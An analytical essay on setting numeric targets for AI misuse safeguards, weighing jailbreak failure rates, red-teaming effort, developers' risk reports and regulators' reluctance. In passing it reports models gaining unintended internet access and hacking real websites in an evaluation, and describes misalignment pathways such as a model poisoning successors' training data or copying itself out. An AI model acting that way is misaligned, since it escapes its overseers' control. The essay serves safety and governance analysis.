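| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The tank therefore needs a SIL 3 system. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of its hardware because manufacturers record how quickly valves and sensors wear out. Software doesn't wear out, but a mistake in its code causes a failure every time certain conditions occur, and only then, so engineers can learn little about the system's software from past failures of other programs.

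For software faults, the standard therefore prescribes development practices that become stricter at each level. For example, it makes no recommendation at SIL 1 about *formal methods*, which use mathematics to specify and check what a program does, but strongly recommends them at SIL 4. Software can meet the requirements for SIL 3 without anyone having measured that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. Aviation regulators take a similar approach to software.

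AI safeguards resemble software in that a prompt that exposes a flaw once can usually expose it again. A standards body could therefore require certain practices, such as layered classifiers and outside red-teaming, instead of a failure rate. But engineers spent decades learning which software practices prevent faults, while AI developers have only a few years of experience with classifiers. Developers can also test directly for the less demanding failure rates, at least for a single classifier and a known set of attacks.

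### From tolerable harm to a required safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* applies the same reasoning to AI. It uses a *risk model*, which breaks the path from the AI system to the harm into steps, to connect three quantities: the risk tolerance, the level of the key risk indicator (how dangerous the model is) and the level of the key control indicator (how well the safeguard must work). Choosing any two determines the third.

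A simple risk model for misuse has three inputs. *N* is the number of capable attackers a year who would use the model, *u* is how much more likely each becomes to succeed with its full help, and *R* is the tolerable number of catastrophes a year. If safeguards fail for a fraction *f* of these attackers, the model adds *N* × *u* × *f* expected catastrophes a year. To keep this below the tolerance:

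*f* ≤ *R* / (*N* × *u*)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are ten capable attackers a year, and full help from the model makes each of them 0.5 percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe. A model without safeguards would then add 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 expected catastrophes a year, or one every 20 years. If the tolerable level is 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years, the safeguards can fail against at most 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002 of attackers, or 1 in 500.

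The limit applies to each attacker over a whole project, not to each prompt. If an attacker could make 300 independent attempts and needed only one to succeed, each attempt could have no more than about a 1 in 150,000 chance of success. The limit also covers every route to the model. If 1 in 100 attackers had unguarded access, as Anthropic's contractors did for biological questions, the developer would miss the target even with perfect classifiers everywhere else.

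The key risk indicator enters through *u*. Suppose experts have estimated how much help a model gives at different scores on a test of biological skill. With the same ten attackers and the same tolerance, the requirements might look like this:

| Model's test score | Added chance of success per attacker | Safeguards may fail for at most |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.1 percentage points | 1 in 100 attackers |
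| 60% | 0.5 percentage points | 1 in 500 attackers |
| 80% | 2 percentage points | 1 in 2,000 attackers |

A developer can also read the table from right to left. If the best safeguards it can build fail for 1 attacker in 100, it should not release a model that scores much above 40%. Campos and colleagues think this direction will often matter more, because developers have few ways to limit the worst risks but more control over how capable their models are. They also point out that developers can do most of this work before a model exists, including choosing the tolerance, building the risk model and setting the thresholds. After training, a developer would measure the model's score and look for dangers that the risk model missed.

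### Who chooses the tolerance?

No calculation can determine how much harm people should accept. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should set this limit through a democratically legitimate process, as the American aviation regulator does for aircraft. Until regulators do, they want developers to state their own limit, consult the public about it, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. A developer that states no limit still accepts some risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how much.

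Someone also has to divide the tolerance, as aviation regulators did. If society accepts 0.001 AI-assisted biological catastrophes a year and ten developers have equally dangerous models, each developer's share is 0.0001 a year. With 20 developers, each share would be half that, and the limit in the example would tighten from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000.

Dividing the allowance works less well for AI than for aircraft. Reliable engines don't make a faulty rudder more likely, but an attacker who can't get past one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model. If nine developers met their limits and the tenth offered an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers could all use the tenth. Anthropic addresses this by assessing both the risk its own systems add to the risk from other developers' systems and the total risk if every developer had similar models and practices. A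 derived target needs the second assessment, since otherwise each developer could justify weak safeguards by pointing to the others.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung prefer risk thresholds in principle, because these directly specify how much risk is too much, while capability thresholds are only an indirect sign of risk. But they consider current risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. If estimates become more reliable, they recommend using risk thresholds more directly.

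That recommendation resembles how the NRC uses core damage frequency, and it seems right for safeguards too. A developer could use the derivation to choose a limit on jailbreaks and publish both. Independent testers could then judge the safeguard against the limit without having to agree on how many terrorists there are.

### If the uplift estimate is wrong

The hardest input to estimate is *u*, the added chance of success. If its true value in the example is 0.05 percentage points, the target would allow the safeguards to fail for 1 attacker in 50, but if it is 5 percentage points, for only 1 in 5,000. If the estimate may be off by a factor of ten in either direction, the requirement could therefore be anywhere from SIL 1 to SIL 3 on the four-level scale of safety integrity levels.

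The number of attackers is also uncertain. If it too could be wrong by a factor of ten, and the two errors are independent, the typical range widens to between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 13,000.

A limit of 1 in 500, based on the middle estimate of uplift, would be too lenient. Suppose a developer considers uplifts of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 percentage points equally likely. The average is 1.85 points, mostly because of the highest figure. An unguarded model would then add 0.185 expected catastrophes a year, so the safeguards could fail for only about 1 attacker in 1,850. Uncertainty about how much the model helps is therefore a reason for a stricter limit, which the developer could safely relax if better evidence ruled out the highest figure.

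Experiments can't measure such small differences directly. If 1% of people succeeded at a task without the model and 1.5% succeeded with it, researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic's experiment on planning how to acquire a virus had eight people in each group. Experiments also take time. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial of how much models help, but that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

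Even a range this wide can be informative if the evidence falls outside it, though critics may call a limit this uncertain falsely precise. Suppose each attacker would spend 100 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of finding one in each hour, and would get the model's full help after finding one. Finding a jailbreak would then have to take about 5,000 hours on average to keep the failure rate below the loosest limit, 1 in 50, and about 50,000 hours to meet a limit of 1 in 500.

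The 1,000-hour bug bounty on Claude Fable 5 supports a mean time to success of at least 333 hours. At that mean, an attacker with 100 hours would succeed about 26% of the time. The true mean may be much higher, but with these inputs the test is about 15 times too small to support even the loosest limit. A developer could reach this conclusion without knowing whether the right limit is 1 in 50 or 1 in 5,000.

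The developer would then have to run much larger tests, restrict who can use the model, or show that something other than classifiers stops attackers. If monitoring caught nine in ten attackers who found a jailbreak, and did so before they could use it, the classifiers could fail ten times as often. But the developer would need evidence that monitoring works against these same attackers, since a person skilled enough to defeat the classifiers may also know how to avoid detection.

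### From red-team hours to expected harm

The example treats every attacker as willing to work for 100 hours. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic way to connect effort with harm. A hypothetical developer hires red-teamers and estimates how much work it takes to get past its safeguards. The developer enters this estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra work would discourage or defeat real attackers.

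Differences in attackers' patience can change the answer greatly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five of the ten attackers give up after 20 hours, four after 100, and one after 1,000. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 5,000 hours on average, each attacker's chance of success is about 0.4%, 2% or 18%, respectively. The average is 2.8%, or 1 in 36, so the safeguards would miss even the 1 in 50 limit. The one patient attacker accounts for almost two-thirds of the expected successes. Developers therefore need to know how long the most determined attackers would keep trying, which they can't learn from a typical red-teaming volunteer.

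Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to keep updating the estimate after release. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the uplift model should show a sharp rise in risk that lasts until the developer fixes the vulnerability. The developer can then use the derivation to decide how quickly to respond, as well as whether to release a model.

A tolerable level of harm can also be converted into a limit on how long jailbreaks stay open. If attackers benefit in proportion to the time a public jailbreak is available, a failure rate of 1 in 500 allows about 17.5 hours a year. A rate of 1 in 50 allows about a week, and 1 in 5,000 allows about two hours. The rewritten tier allowed nine days out of 184, or about 1 in 20, so it would be too lenient for every version of the worked example.

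Anthropic's forecast from May 2025 allowed highly effective public jailbreaks on up to 10% to 20% of days. With these inputs, that would add 0.005 to 0.01 expected catastrophes a year, 50 to 100 times the tolerance. The inputs are invented and a single day of access may be of little use, so this doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. If Anthropic published real estimates, readers could repeat the calculation and see whether its forecast was good enough.

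### Estimating the other inputs

SaferAI, the organisation behind *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, has tried to estimate such inputs for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. Barrett and colleagues divide each attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

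Barrett and colleagues start from a model's results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Experts judge what a criminal could do with a model that can solve certain tasks. They do this in a *Delphi study*, in which they give estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. Barrett and colleagues also use language models to simulate experts, which lets them produce far more estimates. Finally, a computer draws a random value from the range for each input and combines the values, repeating this thousands of times to show how uncertain the total is.

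They find that AI makes attacks more effective, but the steps it helps with differ between models. It might help criminals reach more victims in one kind of attack and raise their chance of success against each victim in another. A developer therefore gains little from safeguards that block help with a step that wasn't limiting the attack.

This method suits cybercrime better than biological attacks, because companies suffer cyberattacks every day and experts can compare some of their estimates with real losses. They have very few biological attacks to learn from. The simulated experts are a weak point, since ten language models trained on similar text may share the same mistake. Their agreement would then produce a narrow range around a wrong answer. The published risk models still have an advantage over an unexplained verdict, because a critic who thinks an estimate is too low can change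 it and recalculate.

The 2026 study *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* derives a safeguard target from a level of risk for one model. Its limit of roughly 1.5% of open public access corresponds to a safeguard that fails about once in 67. The study measures harm in dollars and uses different assumptions from the worked example, so it is a coincidence that its result falls within the example's range. It does show that researchers can already complete the calculation, even if the resulting number is uncertain.

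### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic seemed to promise something similar in February 2026. When it rewrote its policy, Anthropic announced that it would publish Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". A reader might have expected estimates like those above, but the first report, published the same month, rated the risks in words:

| Threat | Anthropic's rating in February 2026 |
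|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research in key fields | "Very low" |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to analysing the risk that remains after its safeguards for each threat, giving an overall assessment, and explaining whether the benefits justify the risks. It does not require numbers for any of this. In the February report, Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". A reader would need some idea of how large the risks are to check that conclusion.

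The February report contains one piece of quantitative reasoning. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by 50% or more in relative terms. It reasons that such sabotage would add about half as much expected harm as the original risk. If that risk were 2%, a 50% increase would raise it to 3%. But Anthropic does not provide the starting figure, so the calculation gives no absolute level of risk.

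### A formula filled with words

The August 2026 report went further by modeling *misalignment* formally. Misalignment here means that an AI system's internal processing departs from what its developer or a reasonable person would approve of. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that its safeguards do not prevent. It considers eight ways such harm could arise, including a model that poisons its successors' training data or copies itself out of Anthropic's systems.

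Anthropic divides the misalignment behind these pathways into forms it already has reason to think exist and severe forms it doesn't know about. It divides the unknown forms again, into *pervasive* misalignment, which would appear across many situations, and *context-dependent* misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, it multiplies three factors: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. Adding the three products gives the risk:

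Risk = Σ (probability × expected harm × fraction not prevented)

If Anthropic assigned a number to each factor, the formula would produce a number. It instead supports the factors with verbal claims.

| Kind of misalignment | What Anthropic claims |
|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low, and safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist, and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm |
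| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low, with less confidence, and safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm |

Words can't be multiplied like this unless each one stands for a numeric range. Two "low" factors multiply to 1 in 100 if "low" means 10%, but to 1 in 10,000 if it means 1%. These results differ by a factor of 100, and a reader who knows only that both factors are "low" can't tell which one applies.

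The structure is still useful because critics can see which claims the argument depends on. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts. He particularly disputes the claim that safeguards would probably prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, since by assumption nobody has noticed the misalignment. He also questions whether the eight pathways cover the danger, because Anthropic thought of them in advance and designed its arguments around them.

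Another claim is that a misaligned model would have to try repeatedly and Anthropic would catch it at least once. Mowshowitz objects that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. One mistake in the set-up may explain all of those occasions, so they are closer to one detection failure than to 141,006. If Anthropic had estimated its chance of catching such problems at 99%, this single failure would have been strong evidence that the estimate was too high, but it is compatible with a claim that Anthropic would "likely" catch them.

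Anthropic judged that its claims supported a rating of "very low" for the misalignment covered by the formula, but raised it to "low" because of uncertainty. It gave a separate rating of "low" to the risk that someone deliberately builds misalignment into a model. Mowshowitz points out that this second rating alone ruled out an overall rating of "very low", because the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. He adds that the terms have no strict definition and that he would lean towards "medium".

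Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported the change from "very low" to "low", which Anthropic attributed to recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers can tell from this change that the rated risk rose, but not whether it doubled or became 50 times larger. Anthropic also revised its February rating because of the contractor gap, and readers can't tell how much that gap mattered.

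Anthropic could keep its verbal terms and publish the numeric range each one covers, as aviation regulators did with "extremely improbable". It already uses numbers to measure how capable its models are. According to Mowshowitz, the August report includes CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the cause of past technical problems at Anthropic. The company thinks a score of 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff, and its internal Model 2 scored 62.8%. The CoBench score is a key risk indicator with a level attached, but Anthropic has not published the tolerance or the key control indicator that would go with it.

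### An outside review of "very low"

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its February rating of the risk from automated research as very low. METR had access to some material that Anthropic did not publish.

Much of the dispute concerned an internal survey about how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because it had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse and its framing could affect the answers. METR's research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

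METR also noted that Anthropic reasoned mainly about whether its models could fully automate research, but AI could greatly speed up AI development before then, and that might be dangerous too. Even a perfect survey about full automation would not have addressed this possibility. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options, along with other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

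METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed that the risk was very low based on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR also published an updated review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make, and reached the same verdict on the evidence.

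Outside reviewers can therefore find serious faults in a risk assessment that contains no numbers. They can check whether a survey was large enough, whether the tally of its answers was correct and whether the argument left out a danger. The rating itself is harder for them to check. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was "very low", but they could have agreed on that wording even if one meant 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 100,000.

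## Why have developers and regulators not stated numbers, and are the reasons good?

Developers have written a lot about why AI risk is hard to quantify, but much less about why their safeguards have no numeric targets. Most of their published explanations address related questions, such as why they can't tell exactly when a model becomes dangerous or why they won't promise a maximum probability of catastrophe. Critics suspect other motives, including fear of legal trouble and reluctance to admit how much risk a company accepts, but the evidence for those motives is circumstantial.

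### Reasons that developers state

Anthropic blamed immature measurement when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Some of its models were clearly close to a capability threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed it. The models passed most of the biology tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they posed little risk, but passing them was not strong evidence of high risk either.

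Anthropic was describing capability thresholds, but its argument also applies to safeguards. A developer that doesn't know how much its model would help an attacker can't calculate how often its safeguards can be allowed to fail. Any limit it published would be partly a guess, and a wrong guess could block useful research or let attackers through.

Testers can measure how well a safeguard works without knowing how dangerous the model behind it is. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it published the share of attacks that its classifiers blocked. It also applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without proof that the models needed them. A developer could likewise set a provisional limit on jailbreaks as a precaution and revise it often, so immature measurement is a weak reason to have no number.

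The industry's fullest explanation comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators could base acceptable failure rates on data and well-understood failures. AI developers have no comparable history, their systems may fail in unprecedented ways, and they would have to model complicated interactions between technology and society. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that a general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a nuclear reactor, and that skills useful for drug discovery can also help someone build a weapon. When developers estimate risks in numbers, they often rely on expert opinion instead of historical data.

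These are strong reasons to distrust a precise annual probability of catastrophe. They apply much less to an attack success rate, because testers produce the data themselves. A safeguard number would belong in the standard that a protected model must meet before release, but the Forum's members express that standard in words. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms, and Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" the risks. A shortage of accident data does not explain why these companies don't state what test result would meet their standards. The Forum lists methods for validating mitigations among its members' current work, so they may not have agreed on a test.

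Anthropic and the Forum both point out that attackers adapt. A developer could pass every test in March and miss its target in April because someone found a new attack. It would be unfair to treat that as a broken promise, and this is why Anthropic won't guarantee its results. But a target doesn't have to guarantee future results. The developer can promise that its safeguard passed a stated test on a stated date, and that it will restrict the model if a later test goes badly. It can keep that promise even if attackers defeat the safeguard.

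Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, makes the most developed case for flexibility. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), an essay in his own name, he argues that rigid commitments make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing if their writers predict the future well. When the predictions are poor, he writes, safety staff waste time on requirements that do little good, their colleagues follow the rules but ignore their purpose, and people come to resent safety work in general.

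Karnofsky also describes how strict consequences affected judgement inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, which he thought would damage it badly and achieve little. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were below these thresholds or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept this justification. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

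This is useful evidence from an insider, although Karnofsky was defending a change he had spent a year promoting. It counts against attaching drastic consequences to a threshold that the company interprets. It counts much less against numbers, because the higher safety levels that created the pressure were largely undefined. Vague wording makes it easier for people under pressure to reach the convenient answer. That would be harder for an outside laboratory scoring a test against a fixed limit. A developer could also make the first consequence of failure milder, such as a retest or restricted access.

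Flexibility can also weaken a commitment. A critic commenting on Karnofsky's post objected that a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky points out that the rewrite was long and difficult, so Anthropic could not change its policy on a whim. But the four revisions that followed by July were much quicker, and outsiders cannot ensure that changing the policy stays difficult.

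Another of his objections applies directly to targets derived from a tolerable level of harm. In his experience, Anthropic worked best towards goals that were ambitious but achievable, as protection against jailbreaks turned out to be. It worked badly towards goals set by asking what would make the risk low, such as stopping state-backed thieves. Those goals seemed so distant that staff could only try long shots or make small improvements and hope that the deadline stayed far away.

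Developers could avoid this problem by publishing the level that safety requires alongside a target they can reach. In the earlier worked example, safety required a universal jailbreak to take about 50,000 hours to find. A developer whose safeguards had lasted 1,000 hours could publish both of those figures and promise to reach 3,000 hours within a year. Staff would have an achievable goal, and the public would know how far the safeguards were from the safe level. Anthropic already lists its own plans beside its recommendations for the industry, so it would only need to add a number to each.

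The last stated reason is secrecy. Anthropic reserves the right to remove trade secrets and information that people could exploit to cause harm from its public Risk Reports. The same concern could apply to targets. If a developer published a 72-hour target for repairing jailbreaks, attackers would know how long a jailbreak might keep working. They would also know to try chemistry first if its published limit were weaker than the one for biology.

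The 2025 paper *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* cites Goodhart's law, the economists' adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, as a reason to keep metrics private. But it also warns that people who study an AI system without knowing its metrics will probably understand it poorly. For safeguards, developers can reduce this conflict by deciding separately whether to hide the test questions, the classifier's cutoff and the target itself. An attacker gains a lot from seeing the questions or the cutoff, but little from learning that fewer than 5% of attacks should succeed.

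### Motives that critics infer

The evidence for the hidden motives below is mainly companies' incentives and the timing of their decisions. This is weaker evidence than an internal email, or a response to a government consultation, in which a developer asked to remove a numeric target for fear of missing it.

Legal exposure is the most concrete of these motives, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. A dispute in February 2026 showed how much a framework's wording can matter. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring models with that rating to have protection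 against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research.

OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. California's Attorney General would not say whether an investigation was under way.

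If the framework had named an autonomy test and a threshold score, the test result would have settled whether the safeguards were required. The ambiguous wording gave OpenAI a defence, but it also gave the Midas Project grounds for its accusation. If OpenAI had always meant what it said in February, clearer wording could have prevented that accusation. The episode shows that vague wording can be legally useful, but not that OpenAI chose it for that reason.

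Legal exposure also can't explain why most developers never had numeric limits. Anthropic declined to specify red-teaming criteria in May 2025, months before California's governor signed the law. Legal exposure might explain why xAI dropped its two numeric limits, which it kept when it reissued its framework two days before the law took effect and removed six months later.

Developers partly admit to the second motive, fear of losing ground to competitors. The Frontier Model Forum quotes Google as saying that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". OpenAI can relax its safeguards in response to a less protective rival, but it must first confirm that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Karnofsky wants the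 most risk reduction "per unit of business pain".

These statements explain why developers make conditional promises, and it is reasonable to infer that competition also keeps numbers out of them. A stricter limit on missed attacks usually means blocking more legitimate customers, and journalists can easily use a published figure to rank a company below its rivals, even if the tests differ. But a company with the best safeguards could advertise a limit that no rival could meet. Anthropic hoped that its original policy would start a "race to the top" on safety. Companies may have avoided competing on numeric limits because customers don't value them enough, or because the leader doubts that its advantage will last.

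The harshest accusation is that companies don't want to state how many deaths they are prepared to risk. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, suspect that an honest estimate of total risk would look unacceptable, and that this gives companies a strong incentive to avoid making one. They published the essay in their own names through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe building superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster. SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* suggests, more mildly, that some developers may already make such estimates privately but keep them quiet "because numbers seem unserious".

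Either motive is plausible. A company that accepted a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of helping to kill a million people would be accepting 100 expected deaths a year, and newspapers would report it that way. But guilt, embarrassment and honest doubt about the estimates would all produce the same silence, so we can't infer the motive from it. A company also wouldn't have to estimate deaths to publish a limit on jailbreaks. At most, it might fear that readers would use the limit to estimate deaths themselves.

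### Why regulators have held back

Politicians and officials have said they fear writing rules that soon become obsolete. In his message vetoing SB 1047, quoted in a California State Assembly committee analysis, Governor Newsom wrote that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The bill contained no numeric target for safeguards, but the concern applies to such targets too. A jailbreak test from September 2023 would have covered little more than conversations in a chat window. Models can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, all of which give attackers new ways to attack.

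Legislators already define which models a law covers by using computing-power thresholds that they expect to become outdated, and they plan for updates. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* explains that under SB 53, California's Department of Technology may recommend changes to key definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model. A legislature could handle a safeguard limit the same way, or let an agency set the number so that updating it doesn't require a new law each time attackers improve.

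Regulators may also have avoided numbers because they depend on developers for information. This reason is inferred, but there is good evidence that information is lacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the shortage of outside checks on developers' compliance partly to scarce public information and the absence of standardised external audits. Without good data, a regulator might choose a limit that no developer could meet or one that every developer already met. The companies with the best data would have a reason to argue for a limit they already met. But a regulator can demand test results before choosing a limit, so the lack of data is a better reason to delay setting one than to never set one.

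Political resistance matters more in the United States than anywhere else that hosts a leading developer's headquarters and has considered binding rules. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that California passed SB 53 a few months after members of Congress failed to impose a ten-year block on most state AI laws. The Trump administration also favoured light regulation. A California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed. A numeric safeguard limit would have been a far heavier requirement, but this doesn't show that legislators considered and rejected one.

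Karnofsky has found in his own policy discussions that officials care a great deal about what developers can do without slowing down, and that it is much easier to require a practice companies already follow. But the Frontier Model Forum argues that society must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable, while legislators mostly require developers to write down and follow their own standards. Developers and legislators each have a respectable reason to leave the number to the other, so neither sets one.

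### Can a bad number be worse than none?

A developer that has to meet a number may find ways to improve the number without improving the safeguard. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies this problem mathematically for online platforms that can show users several versions of the same harmful content. If a safety metric scores two equivalent versions differently, the platform can promote the better-scoring one and look safer while doing just as much harm. In the paper's tests, a metric that treated equivalent versions as a group did not produce these false assurances.

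Jailbreak tests have a similar weakness. Suppose testers write 25 versions of each of 40 forbidden questions, and the model answers 20 of the resulting 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 2%. If those 20 prompts belong to 20 different questions, an attacker who tries every version can get answers to half the questions. Counting a question as failed when the model answers any version of it would raise the measured rate to 50%. It would also stop a developer from improving its score by blocking a few exact wordings.

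Lenient targets create a different danger. If a safeguard currently lets through 1% of attacks and a regulator sets the limit at 5%, the developer can loosen its classifiers to please customers and still advertise that it meets the official standard. Anthropic considered defining its higher safety levels so that compliance would be easy, but decided that this would go against the purpose of the policy. A company less concerned about safety might have chosen differently and received credit for meeting its target.

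Verbal standards can distort priorities too. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard was to be "highly protected", with no number attached. Karnofsky says it led the company to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on the speed of outgoing data. He thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, "unsexy" improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. Avoiding numbers does not prevent this, because people can optimise for whatever their managers and the public will judge them by.

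Numbers risk false precision, because a reader may take a figure such as 99% at face value. Even so, Collman and colleagues want companies to publish estimates, even ones that are partly guesses, and to show how uncertain those estimates are. They think the exercise has worked if critics say the numbers are wrong, because the critics then have something specific to dispute.

They also argue that words can convey too much confidence. For example, Google DeepMind's framework refers to models "reaching" a critical level of capability. Collman and colleagues change this to models "assessed as" reaching it, because the company can act only on its assessment, which may be wrong. The original wording hides that possibility. A percentage with a margin of error would at least show readers that the developer was unsure.

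SaferAI makes a related point by describing a conversation that its staff say they have had quite often. One person thinks ASL-3 protection is inadequate because of a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts the chance of that scenario at about 5% and considers this acceptable, partly because holding back AI also has risks. Much of their disagreement is about how much risk to accept, but the tier's name made it look like a disagreement about whether the safeguards were good enough.

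Even people inside Anthropic interpreted the ASL-3 security standard differently. According to Karnofsky, some believed it required stopping skilled technical employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them. Others thought it didn't cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic probably met that easier version even without its limits on outgoing data. So staff could sincerely disagree about whether the company was doing far too little or more than enough.

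The same thing happened with jailbreaks. Karnofsky counts Anthropic's protection against them as a partial success. A commenter on his post replied that about ten hours of work could break almost any model, which would barely inconvenience someone serious about building a weapon. The commenter admitted having thought about the question for only about five hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in the 1,000-hour bug bounty, which suggests that the estimate is too low for that model. But if Anthropic's policy had required that a jailbreak take at least 100 hours of work, the two could have settled the argument with a test.

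A bad number is worse than none if people treat it as proof of safety and stop looking for other evidence, but better than none if it lets critics see how weak the standard is. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 was poorly specified, but outsiders could work out what it would allow, which they could not have done with a word like "robust". The harm from a lenient limit therefore depends heavily on whether independent people can inspect the test and whether anyone can tighten the limit.

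### Between words and fixed numbers

Karnofsky favours a system inspired by the FDA, the American drug regulator, in which developers choose how to argue that their risks are low. Anthropic's current recommendations take this form and ask for a "strong argument". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company judges its own case: "They decide what is a good argument." He acknowledges the fair retort that a government that can reject any argument could use this power as an arbitrary veto.

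Stating in advance what would count as failure would limit the discretion of both developers and regulators. Drug companies normally have to specify a trial's main outcome before it begins, and the FDA judges the result. An AI developer could likewise argue in prose that its safeguards are adequate, but agree that the argument fails if an outside team finds a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. The developer could not then dismiss the jailbreak, and the regulator could not invent a new objection after a clean test. Reviewers would have to check that weak safeguards would be likely to trigger the failure conditions. Otherwise, a developer could choose a condition, such as a confirmed terrorist attack, that would almost never reveal a problem in time.

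Developers could show numeric targets only to auditors, and Anthropic's rules for external review show how this could work. Anthropic may redact the Risk Report it gives reviewers only where the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it, not merely because material is sensitive. It asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether they agree with its reasons for hiding material from the public. A reviewer could therefore see a secret limit on outgoing data, check it against test results, and publish only whether Anthropic met it.

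The public would have to trust the reviewer, and there are few suitable reviewers. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviews. He also thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on individual companies. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could help create independent reviewers by committing to work with them.

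A developer could also quietly change a sealed target after a bad result. To prevent this, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. Auditors could then confirm that they were using the original target without revealing it. This approach suits security targets better than jailbreak targets, because outsiders can test a public model for jailbreaks themselves but can't legally try to steal its weights.

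A developer can set a relative target, such as promising that its safeguards will be no weaker than last year's, without anyone having to decide how much harm is tolerable. Anthropic does this by using its initial classifiers as a minimum. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has also said it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective mitigations if it can do so at a similar cost.

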